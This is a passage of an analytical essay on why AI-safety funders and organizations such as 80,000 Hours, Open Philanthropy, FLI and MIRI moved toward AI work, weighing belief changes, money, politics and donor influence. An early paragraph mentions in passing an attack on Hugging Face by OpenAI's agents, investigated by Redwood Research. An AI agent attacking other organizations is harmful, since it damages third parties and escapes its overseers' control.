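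Advocates can also close a political opening by overreaching. Berger wondered whether they overstepped before the 2024 backlash. In *the flood*, Leicht fears that employees of AI companies will repeat the mistake if they use their new wealth to reach "too greedily" for political influence.

The polls suggest that campaigners' influence was limited. Much of the rise in concern had happened by 2023, long before FLI's advertisements, so the advertisements can't have caused that part of it. Safety organizations also didn't cause ChatGPT's popularity or the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. But they did influence what lawmakers learned about the attack, because Redwood Research, a Coefficient Giving grantee, helped investigate it.

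AI safety organizations had even less to do with the opening created by the Nvidia scandal. Lau and colleagues report that the scandal strengthened a bipartisan push for tighter controls on chip exports to China, and that House leaders of both parties supported new restrictions in the defense bill. In spring 2023, Muehlhauser had proposed that the government track advanced chips, and people who had spent the years since working out how to do it were ready when Congress became interested.

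## Donor preferences and reputation as an explanation

An organization may also change strategy because its donors, or the people its staff spend time with, want it to, even if they never ask. A funder can choose applicants who already agree with it, and those organizations then grow faster than the rest. Other organizations may guess what the funder wants and ask for money only for that.

### Dependence on one funder

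80,000 Hours got most of its money from Open Philanthropy in the three years before it decided to focus on AGI. The table compares the awards in Open Philanthropy's grant records with the income in 80,000 Hours' *Financial accounts*.

| Year | Income of 80,000 Hours | Open Philanthropy's awards as a share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $4.7 million | About 90% |
| 2023 | $17.8 million | About 89% |
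| 2024 | $12.7 million | About 52% |

The shares are rough, because 80,000 Hours may have counted an award as income in a different year. The 2024 share comes from a single grant of $6.6 million for general support. The largest grant of 2022 was $3 million for advertising, according to Open Philanthropy's *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2022)*.

Coefficient Giving has probably provided around 60% or more of 80,000 Hours' funding over the organization's whole life. It is the only donor above £2 million on the list that 80,000 Hours publishes. If every other listed donor gave the most its bracket allows, and "several anonymous donors" means five in each bracket, together they would have given about £18 million. That leaves £27 million of the £45 million total for Coefficient Giving and any gifts too small to list.

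These grants came from Open Philanthropy's program for capacity building on global catastrophic risks. 80,000 Hours could still write about malaria, but it did so largely with money from that program.

Other field-builders also relied heavily on Open Philanthropy. In a report on the EA Forum, the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research counted $419 million given from 2021 to 2023 for work that supports effective altruism indirectly, such as recruiting, career advice and research on which causes to fund. Open Philanthropy gave $299 million of it, or 71%, and also supplied much of the money given away by EA Funds, another large funder. The yearly total rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023, mostly because of changes in Open Philanthropy's spending. Some critics worried that its dominance made the community less accountable.

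A charity can limit this kind of dependence. GiveWell caps the support it takes from Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving at 20% of its operating expenses (GiveWell 2017). The accounts of 80,000 Hours don't suggest that it has a similar cap.

The case for donor influence on 80,000 Hours is fairly strong. Its main funder, Open Philanthropy, was becoming more worried about AI, paid it from a budget for catastrophic risks, and could have forced it to shrink by not renewing a grant or two. Nobody has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy asked for the March 2025 change, but so much money was at stake that a request wouldn't have been necessary.

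Still, some of the dependence resulted from what 80,000 Hours believed. One of its largest donors from 2014 to 2018 explained on the forum that they had stopped giving because they disagreed about AI and thought 80,000 Hours was persuading people to leave careers that were valuable by other standards. If an organization ranks AI first, donors who disagree will leave and donors who agree will make up a larger share of its income. 80,000 Hours began ranking AI first in 2016, before Open Philanthropy's first grant.

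80,000 Hours could also have afforded to disappoint its funder for a while. Over 2023 and 2024, its income exceeded its spending by about $11 million, more than its budget for 2025. In mid-2025 it wasn't raising money. That year it received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy for marketing, yet it decided to cut its marketing from about $3 million a year to $1 million because its own analysis found that ads weren't attracting promising users cheaply enough.

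### The areas Good Ventures dropped

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and, by default, would not take on new causes in the near term. The work it dropped made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking, which would be somewhat under $30 million, and less than 10% of its grantmaking in any one area. Good Ventures wrote that it had expanded too fast for its leaders to keep up, and that it wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt "more bought in" to. It stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision was not a judgment on the value of the work. It also said it was very likely giving up significant opportunities to do good.

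*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* points out that neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of what had lost funding. Berger announced the decision to forum readers in *An update from Good Ventures*, where commenters pieced together a partial list that included wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and digital minds (AI systems that might have experiences of their own).

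Moskovitz answered questions under the post at length. He objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations. He wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He gave the example of insect welfare. It cost little money, but he had thought about it for a long time without becoming convinced that it was a better use of funds than helping chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred that someone who felt strongly about it take over.

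Moskovitz also felt responsible for what grantees did. He had disagreed with the results of grants too often to trust the community by default, and said he didn't trust Open Philanthropy's judgment enough either. He didn't want to find out that he had paid for an event that gave a platform to someone he loathed. Putting another organization between himself and the grantee wouldn't help. People in San Francisco blamed him and Tuna for supporting a controversial district attorney because of a 2019 grant to a group that later backed the man. The grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz hadn't voted for him.

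The cuts hurt a few organizations badly. Open Philanthropy had supplied about half the budget of Wild Animal Initiative, which studies wild animal welfare. According to *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, The Navigation Fund made a non-binding commitment to help through 2026, but the charity didn't think it could rely on that money afterward. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, found replacement funding for its insect work but lacked secure funding for other projects on invertebrates and wild animals. Berger apologized to the grantees for the surprise.

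Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, was the most persistent critic. Because Lightcone became ineligible even though it works on AI safety, he thought Good Ventures was blacklisting certain associations and conclusions rather than just narrowing its priorities. He argued that AI risk is too complicated for a funder to decide in advance which conclusions researchers may reach. He also said Open Philanthropy had discouraged his attempts to bring in other donors. Moskovitz replied that he had needed "broad strokes" because he couldn't know every grantee, but he regretted the time lost in finding other donors and accepted a good deal of responsibility for it.

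### Cost to the donor and merit of the work

Moskovitz said he thought all the dropped areas were valuable in expectation. He wanted to drop work that he had low conviction in and that had the most potential for trouble. A small calculation shows that this position can be consistent.

Suppose a donor funds a program only if it does at least $2 of good for each dollar of cost, and counts stress and lost reputation as costs. A small program costs $1 million a year and does $3 million of good. If it also causes stress and lost reputation that the donor would pay $1 million to avoid, the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5. A program that costs $50 million and does $150 million of good, with the same $1 million of added cost, still has a ratio of 2.9. The donor therefore drops the small program and keeps the large one, even though both do $3 of good per dollar granted.

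Another donor might mind the trouble much less. If they would pay only $200,000 to avoid it, the ratio is 2.5 and they should fund the small program. But if the first donor had stopped funding the program because it did only $1.5 million of good, no donor with the same standard should fund it.

The evidence mostly fits the view that Good Ventures wanted to avoid trouble. It hoped other donors would step in, and one did. In October 2025 Berger reported that Good Ventures was again open to work on digital minds. The motive is less clear for insect welfare, because Moskovitz also had some doubts about its merit.

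None of this explains why more money went to AI. The budget for farm animal welfare stayed the same, and some of the cuts were to AI work. But Moskovitz did write that AI safety deserved more of the donors' attention in this period, and that he already felt "more than fully occupied" with AI safety.

Donor preferences also affected which AI work got funded. In the same October 2025 update, Berger said that Good Ventures would now consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work. Republicans had controlled the White House and Congress since January, so for most of a year the field's largest funder seems to have limited its support for the groups Republican officials were most likely to listen to, and the limit came from its donors. Berger had already written that Tuna and Moskovitz were getting more involved and that their views would be reflected in some decisions his staff used to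 make alone. The staff had little leverage because the couple supplied most of the grant money and, according to Open Philanthropy's *Governance* page, also covered the organization's running costs.

### Reputation after FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried had been the best-known donor in effective altruism. After his company collapsed, Moskovitz found that outsiders saw him as just another follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview, even though the two had funded separate foundations. In his essay *Works in Progress*, he discussed what happens when effective altruists are overconfident, and wrote that he obeys the law without working out each time whether breaking it would do more good. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarizes Habryka's claim that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this constrained Open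 Philanthropy.

Tuna told Forbes India that she preferred to "emphasise the ideas over the label" of effective altruism. Coefficient Giving said its relationship with effective altruism hadn't changed, and it kept funding the community after changing its name, so the new name doesn't necessarily reflect the same retreat.

Bankman-Fried and his trading firm, Alameda Research, are on 80,000 Hours' donor list, though their gifts came to at most £500,000, or about 1% of all it has received. The damage was to the organization's advice, because it had long told some readers to earn a lot and give it away. The 2023 edition of its career guide presented Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale and put more emphasis on avoiding harm.

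In December 2023, 80,000 Hours announced that it would leave its parent organization, Effective Ventures, and it completed the move in April 2025 with two new boards. It expected the move to give it more legal, financial and reputational independence. But it kept its main funder, Open Philanthropy, which had also supported Effective Ventures. Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation — General Support* lists $11.4 million from Open Philanthropy in December 2022, the month after FTX failed.

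These organizations may have moved toward AI to escape the damaged reputation of effective altruism. An organization that works on AI safety can recruit people who have never heard of effective altruism or don't like it. 80,000 Hours started trying to reach such "AI-first" audiences after it changed strategy, and the report on indirect funding found growing interest in building the AI safety field outside the movement.

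But focusing on AI was a poor way to avoid criticism. One commenter pointed out that most of the bad press about effective altruism concerned FTX and the risks of AI, while the areas Good Ventures dropped had attracted very little. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid embarrassment would have kept funding mosquito nets and cut the AI policy work. Moskovitz continued the policy work because he believed in it, even though he was anxious about retribution for the couple's national political activity.

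### Two opposite charges of bias

Some critics say that rich donors bought public alarm about AI and the regulation that followed. Their best evidence is the fellows in Washington. The money did increase the number of people making the case for concern and regulation, but the charge explains the donors' motives less well. Open Philanthropy was worried about AI before there was much to gain from regulating it, and it gave $225,000 to essays that mostly argued for less concern. Public worry also rose before the largest campaigns began.

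The critics' suspicion about motive depends on Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, which strict licensing might protect from smaller competitors.

Other critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same investment, that it has made Coefficient Giving too gentle with AI companies and unwilling to fund calls for a halt. They can also point to the $30 million given to OpenAI in 2017, to Karnofsky's job at Anthropic, and to 80,000 Hours. The former donor reported a common view, which they didn't share, that 80,000 Hours was probably more responsible than any other organization for the many effective altruists now making AI more capable. A staff member replied that they worried about this a lot. When 80,000 Hours had asked people in the field whether to recommend jobs at AI companies, some had basically said no, but it still thought such jobs were sometimes a good idea.

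Tuna answers by pointing to the transfer of the stake to a nonprofit vehicle. That addresses the concern about personal profit, but not friendships or the habit of seeing a company's staff as allies. The couple had also held the shares for about four years before the transfer.

A second answer is that the funder doesn't believe in a halt. Open Philanthropy's newsletter (2025) mentioned two posts by Berger and Oehlsen on why the organization supports work both to harness AI's benefits and to reduce its risks. Anyone who expects large benefits from AI has a reason to oppose an indefinite ban, whether or not they own shares in an AI company.

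The grants provide weak evidence both for and against this explanation. Muehlhauser's 2023 proposals included a way to shut down large training runs, and Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which investigated OpenAI. Moskovitz also seems to have supplied about $500,000 of PauseAI Global's 2026 grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which suggests he was willing to fund a group calling for a pause. But that amount is tiny compared with the $1 billion expected for AI that year, and it didn't go through Coefficient Giving.

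Both charges could be true, because a funder could be biased toward rules that burden small companies and against any rule that would stop the large ones. A fairer test would compare how its grantees treat Anthropic with how they treat OpenAI, in which the couple have no stake. If the grantees criticized both companies equally for similar conduct, the couple's stake in Anthropic would probably not matter much.

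### Shared forecasts and shared staff

People in AI safety also influence each other without exchanging money. 80,000 Hours reordered its list of the world's most pressing problems to match researchers' current views on catastrophic risks. It also arranged weekly guest talks and helped its staff work from AI-focused shared offices. Lempel left 80,000 Hours and later managed Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk work. Tallinn co-founded FLI, funds MIRI and has given at least £100,000 to 80,000 Hours. Most of these people read the same forecasts.

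The former donor described an imaginary man, Bob, who is doing well in one cause but moves to AI because effective altruists seem to agree that it matters more. Bob can't say how his new work improves anything, but he defers to the movement's leaders, who approve of it. Because he is relying on their judgment, counting him as another person convinced by the case for AI counts the leaders' opinion twice.

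When several organizations shift toward AI, their shifts are much stronger evidence that AGI is close if they reached their views independently. Suppose each organization has an 80% chance of shifting if AGI is close and a 40% chance if it isn't. One shift is then twice as likely if AGI is close, and five independent shifts are 32 times as likely (2^5). Someone who initially gave a 20% chance that AGI is close should raise it to 89% after seeing five independent shifts. If all five organizations relied on a single forecast, their shifts count as one, and the chance rises only to 33%.

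Suppose the outsider thinks full independence and copying are equally likely. The chance that all five shift is then about 56% if AGI is close and 21% if it isn't, so the five shifts are only about 2.7 times as likely if AGI is close. The outsider's estimate that it is close should rise to 41%. A serious possibility of copying removes most of the extra evidence that five shifts would provide over one, because five matching decisions are much more likely to come from copying than from five separate mistakes.

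Pressure to conform can also lead people who disagree to leave. The former donor expected that anyone at 80,000 Hours who came to doubt the priority of AI would leave, and that the organization wouldn't change. The staff member who replied said that 80,000 Hours tries to remain open to changing its mind, but agreed that whether it could drop AI in practice was a good question.

The organizations disagreed about what to do. MIRI lost hope in technical research while Open Philanthropy was spending more on it, and SFF added rounds for animals and climate change while 80,000 Hours was narrowing its work. Copying therefore explains their shared sense of urgency better than it explains the strategies they chose.

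FLI kept campaigning over the objections of Buterin, its largest donor. It could do so because his gift was unconditional and he couldn't take it back. Wild Animal Initiative lacked this protection because it depended on its funder to keep renewing its grants.

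## How to tell the explanations apart

Changed beliefs, money, political openings and donor preferences each fit some of the facts, and an organization can act for several reasons. Five questions help separate them. Which came first, the change in belief, the change in money or the political opening? Did AI get a larger share of the budget, or did spending grow in every area? Did organizations with different donors and finances make the same move? If the supposed cause went away, did the strategy change back? Did the organization give up something it valued?

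### Why foundations change course

The little research on other foundations gives some idea of what to expect, but most of it concerns funders that stop paying for something. For *Foundation Exits*, Behrens and Gordillo (2019) invited 134 foundations belonging to Independent Sector, an American association of foundations and nonprofits, to complete a survey, and only 17 did. These had most often ended work because of changes in their finances, leadership or priorities. They also mentioned politics, other outside conditions, and how likely a strategy was to succeed.

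Seventeen foundations are too few for a reliable base rate, and ending a program is different from expanding one. But other lists of reasons are similar. GrantCraft's *Foundations Moving On* (2013), a guide for funders, mentions changes in strategy, shrinking resources, or both. *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2026) mentions strategies, budgets, political windows and new leaders. This post is based on *When Shift Happens* (2025), an article that draws on earlier research, interviews and focus groups.

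The four explanations leave out changes in leadership. Berger became Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive in July 2023, Bourgon took over MIRI that October, and Bowerman took over 80,000 Hours in January 2024. Each organization announced a new plan for its AI work within 15 months of the change.

An organization may also choose a new leader because it already wants to change. One person interviewed in Devex's *Diversity, thinking outside the box offer templates for guiding CEO transitions* said that foundations looking for a chief executive tend to recognize that they need a "major shift". Something similar may have happened at MIRI, which gave up on its main research program years before Bourgon took over. This explanation fits 80,000 Hours less well, because the vacancy there resulted from the collapse of FTX. By March 2025, staff had discussed the new strategy for more than a year,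 so the discussion may have started around the time Bowerman arrived. He may have been more convinced of short timelines than his predecessors, or he may have given the organization enough stability to act.

The survey also shows why a funder's own account needs checking. Nine of 14 foundations said they had helped grantees build their capacity while withdrawing, but only one of 18 nonprofits reported getting such help. The two groups were describing different withdrawals, so their answers don't directly contradict each other. Bell and colleagues add that the staff who have to announce a withdrawal often don't control the decision, or don't know much about how their superiors reached it.

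### What changed first

80,000 Hours seems to have changed its beliefs before its strategy. In its original announcement, it thanked people in effective altruism for encouraging it to check whether its earlier plans were in line with its beliefs about AI timelines. The organization already had more money than it was spending, and the US government had just turned against AI regulation, so neither new funding nor a friendlier government explains the timing.

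But people can also adopt a belief to justify a decision, so the best evidence is a forecast that someone wrote down before the decision. Most of what 80,000 Hours has published about its earlier thinking dates from after the announcement. The evidence for Open Philanthropy is better, because Cotra published her shorter timelines in August 2022, before FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Open Philanthropy's technical grants didn't triple until 2025, more than two years after Cotra's post. Like Berger, Favaloro blamed a shortage of grantmakers, but he also said that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready for funding. During those years the fortune behind Good Ventures also recovered, governments held summits and AI models became much better research subjects, so we can't tell from the order of events which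 of these factors mattered most.

Buterin gave FLI the coins two years before the pause letter and almost five years before the television advertisements, so the gift made the advertisements possible but didn't trigger them. The letter came four months after ChatGPT's release, which fits the idea that FLI was responding to a political opening. But the advertisements began in February 2026, when the White House was still hostile to regulation.

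An organization may also change strategy because of something it expects to happen. EA Funds redesigned its AI fund because it expected a great deal of new money, most of which donors have not yet given. Someone who looked only at past events would wrongly conclude that the money had no effect on the redesign.

### AI's share and the total

AI's share of Coefficient Giving's budget rose in 2025. Without that rise, AI grants would have grown by about $100 million less that year. Around a third of that $100 million also depended on the total budget growing, so neither change alone explains that third.

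The evidence from 80,000 Hours is simpler because some of its other work shrank. It planned to release about 18 fewer podcast episodes a year on subjects other than AI, even though it had more staff and money than before. Growth alone would not explain this cut. The headhunting service, however, didn't have to change. According to 80,000 Hours' *What 80k programmes will be delivering in the near-term*, the service already focused on AI because it couldn't cover everything.

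FLI's total spending nearly tripled from 2023 to 2025, but the way it divided the money changed much less. Grants to other charities went from 56% of spending to 58%. It looks as if FLI decided to use its endowment faster. However, marketing's share doubled, which supports the view that FLI became more interested in persuading the public, and the grants themselves shifted from research toward policy and advocacy.

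### Organizations with different donors

FLI relied on Buterin's gift, Open Philanthropy on Good Ventures, and MIRI on several donors. All three expanded their work on AI policy in 2023 or 2024, so one donor's wishes can't explain the pattern. Growing wealth can't explain it either, since Open Philanthropy and FLI both had large investment losses in 2022. All three saw the release of ChatGPT and the political reaction to it, and they shared many of the same forecasts and friends. The comparison therefore favors changed beliefs or a political opening as the explanation, but it can't rule out copying.

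A second comparison is between organizations in the same community that made different choices. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the effective altruism community, whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving. When 80,000 Hours announced its new focus, the chief of staff to CEA's chief executive called reducing AI risk critically important but said CEA would keep its "principles-first" approach of promoting the general ideas of effective altruism and leaving people to apply them to different causes. If that funder had wanted all its grantees to narrow their work to AI, CEA should have felt the pressure too. But a funder might be happy to have one organization specialize while another stays broad, so CEA's choice is only modest evidence against donor pressure.

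### When the supposed cause went away

The reversal test supports money as the explanation for the changes in global health funding. Open Philanthropy cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations when its assets fell and increased it greatly once those assets recovered, while its view of malaria programs hardly changed.

The simple political explanation fits the evidence less well. Washington turned against AI regulation in 2025, yet FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent more on influencing policy that year. Open Philanthropy may have been an exception, but it published no total for its policy grants.

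The first reason 80,000 Hours gave for its new strategy was that AGI was plausible by 2030, and a December 2025 copy of its announcement still included that claim. The organization had said it would revisit its priorities after 2025. Early in 2026 it replaced "by 2030" with "within the next decade" but kept the strategy. In a May strategy statement, 80,000 Hours (2026) still ranked the dangers of advanced AI as the world's most pressing problems "by a considerable margin".

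The following numbers only illustrate how much this should change a reader's mind. Suppose the reader begins with even odds that the 2030 date drove the decision. Suppose also that the chance of 80,000 Hours moving its dates later and still keeping the strategy was 30% if the date drove the decision and 60% if it didn't. Seeing that outcome halves the odds, so the probability that the date drove the decision falls from 50% to 33%.

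A reader who started at 80% would end at 67%, and one who started at 20% would end at 11%. Readers who disagreed before will still disagree, but they should all find the 2030 date a less convincing explanation than they did.

The 30% is well above zero because 80,000 Hours had set a high threshold for changing course, had only recently reorganized its programs, and may not have changed its forecast much. If the forecast changed so little that the 30% should be 50%, the reader who started with even odds would end at 45% and would have learned very little.

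The longer dates may also have lost support almost as soon as they appeared on the website. In May, according to a summary on the EA Forum, Todd was arguing that AI research could be automated within a few years. By July, Wiblin had shortened his own timelines by about a year. If staff were hearing arguments like these, the organization would have had little reason to reverse its strategy that spring, even if the 2030 date had originally been decisive.

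The main reply to the reversal test is that the case for concentrating on AGI holds if AGI arrives at any time within a decade, because, as Wiblin argued, even ten years is a short time to prepare. Only one of the five empirical reasons in the May statement is a forecast. The others are that AI could transform the world quickly, that the stakes may be existential, that only a few thousand people work on the problem, and that laws and norms are still forming.

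To take account of this reply, suppose the decision is equally likely to have depended on expecting AGI by about 2030, on expecting it within a decade, or on neither. If the observed outcome still has a 30% chance under the first possibility and has a 60% chance under the other two, the three probabilities become 20%, 40% and 40%. The chance that timelines mattered falls only from 67% to 60%. Keeping the strategy is therefore decent evidence that the decision didn't depend on the 2030 date, but very weak evidence that it didn't depend on timelines at all.

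We could decide between the remaining possibilities only if the forecast changed much more, say to 2050. The May statement contains a small hint. In it, 80,000 Hours wrote that AI would "likely by 2040" be able to do most economically valuable mental work, and potentially much sooner. That is 14 years away, so the organization apparently thought its case could hold even if the date fell outside the decade. But it explained in a footnote that it had chosen conservative timelines so the page wouldn't go out of date, and asked readers not to treat them as its current view.

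Open Philanthropy's technical program would be just as hard to test this way. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which Open Philanthropy published in early 2025, argued that many researchers and developers expected human-level AI within a decade and that the possibility was worth planning for immediately. It acknowledged that nobody knew how long rapid progress would last. That argument would still hold if a forecast moved from 2030 to 2034.

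### What each organization gave up

People are more likely to mean what they say when acting on it means giving something up or taking a risk. 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus even though staff expected fewer people to discover effective altruism through their work. One staff member told a critic that the change might reach less of the traditional audience, which "might even reduce our impact on AI". MIRI put policy ahead of the research it was best known for, while thinking the policy work would probably fail. FLI kept campaigning after its largest donor objected.

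These losses make it hard to explain the strategies as mere public relations. But they don't show which belief was responsible, and an organization other than FLI might also accept such losses to please its funder.

Coefficient Giving's recent growth in AI grantmaking required less sacrifice because its other large programs grew too. A funder only moderately worried about AI might do the same when it has plenty of money. Coefficient Giving's choices will be better evidence of its beliefs if its assets fall again and it has to decide whether to protect AI grants or funding for malaria nets. The 2023 cuts don't clearly show its priorities, because GiveWell's programs happened to be the ones closest to the funding bar.

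### The evidence together

In the table, "strong" means that more than one test supports an explanation or that the direct evidence for it is unusually good. "Weak" means that the facts are consistent with an explanation but fit others at least as well.

| Organization | Changed beliefs | Money | Political opening | Donor preferences and reputation | Other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Strong for AI's larger share | Strong for higher total giving | Moderate for policy work in 2023–24, weak later | Moderate for the choice of policy grants, weak for AI's growth | Strong: hiring and the supply of good projects |
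| 80,000 Hours | Strong for shorter timelines, weak for 2030 in particular | Weak | Weak | Moderate: heavy dependence, but no known request | Moderate: stable leadership |
| FLI | Moderate: older distrust of companies, newer urgency | Moderate: the gift made campaigning affordable | Strong for the 2023 letter, weak for the 2026 advertisements | Contradicted for its largest donor | Little evidence |
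| MIRI | Strong: lost hope in research | Little evidence | Strong: the public response of 2023 | Little evidence | Weak: new chief executive |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Weak | Strong for growth in 2026 | Weak | Strong: Tallinn decides how far to trust each recommender | Moderate: more good policy applicants |
| EA Funds | Weak | Strong: expected AI fortunes | No evidence | Little evidence | Strong: departing staff |

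Several causes acted together at MIRI. If MIRI had been pessimistic about research but the public had not become receptive, it might have kept searching for a plan, as it had since 2020. If MIRI had still believed in its research when the public became receptive, it could have left policy to others.

At Coefficient Giving, beliefs affected how it divided its money, wealth determined how much there was, and hiring determined how quickly staff could spend it. At 80,000 Hours, shorter timelines probably made the new strategy attractive, stable leadership made it practical, and a sympathetic funder made it safe. FLI had long distrusted AI companies, but Buterin's gift let it act on that distrust at a scale that was impossible in 2020.

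The tests aren't fully independent. The lost podcast episodes at 80,000 Hours are evidence both that AI's share rose and that the organization gave something up, but they reflect a single decision, and a reader who counts it twice will be too confident.

Donor influence on 80,000 Hours is the hardest entry to judge, because the organization's public announcements would look the same whether it followed Open Philanthropy or responded independently to the same evidence.

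### Records that would settle more

Some of the missing evidence probably exists in private files.

- Internal forecasts from before each decision would show whether timelines really moved first. A staff member at 80,000 Hours mentioned a longer strategy document behind the 2025 announcement, with footnotes on the definition of AGI that the public version left out. Dated drafts with probabilities would be especially useful.
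- Board papers would show which alternatives the leaders considered. At 80,000 Hours, they might reveal whether anyone proposed the same focus on AI before Bowerman arrived. At FLI, they could explain why it withdrew so much more from the endowment in 2025.
- Messages between 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy from 2023 to early 2025 would show whether the funder asked for a change, learned about it in advance, or heard about it along with everyone else.
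- Yearly figures for each part of Open Philanthropy's AI program, all on the same definitions and going back to 2015, would show when AI's share began to grow. Separate totals for policy would also show whether it cut that work when Washington lost interest.
- Conditions for reversal, published in advance, would make it much easier to test future explanations.

Bell and colleagues recommend that funders publish such conditions from the start, so grantees know why a funder has entered a field and what would make it leave. The signs that 80,000 Hours planned to identify in 2025 would have served this purpose, but the May 2026 statement doesn't list any. It includes only a general promise to change priorities if 80,000 Hours no longer thinks making advanced AI go well is the most pressing global problem.

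A more useful promise would include a date and a number. For example, 80,000 Hours could agree to resume new research on other causes if, at the end of 2028, its median forecast for AGI was later than 2045. If the forecast then moved that far and the strategy stayed the same, outsiders would have much better evidence than they got from the small change in 2026.
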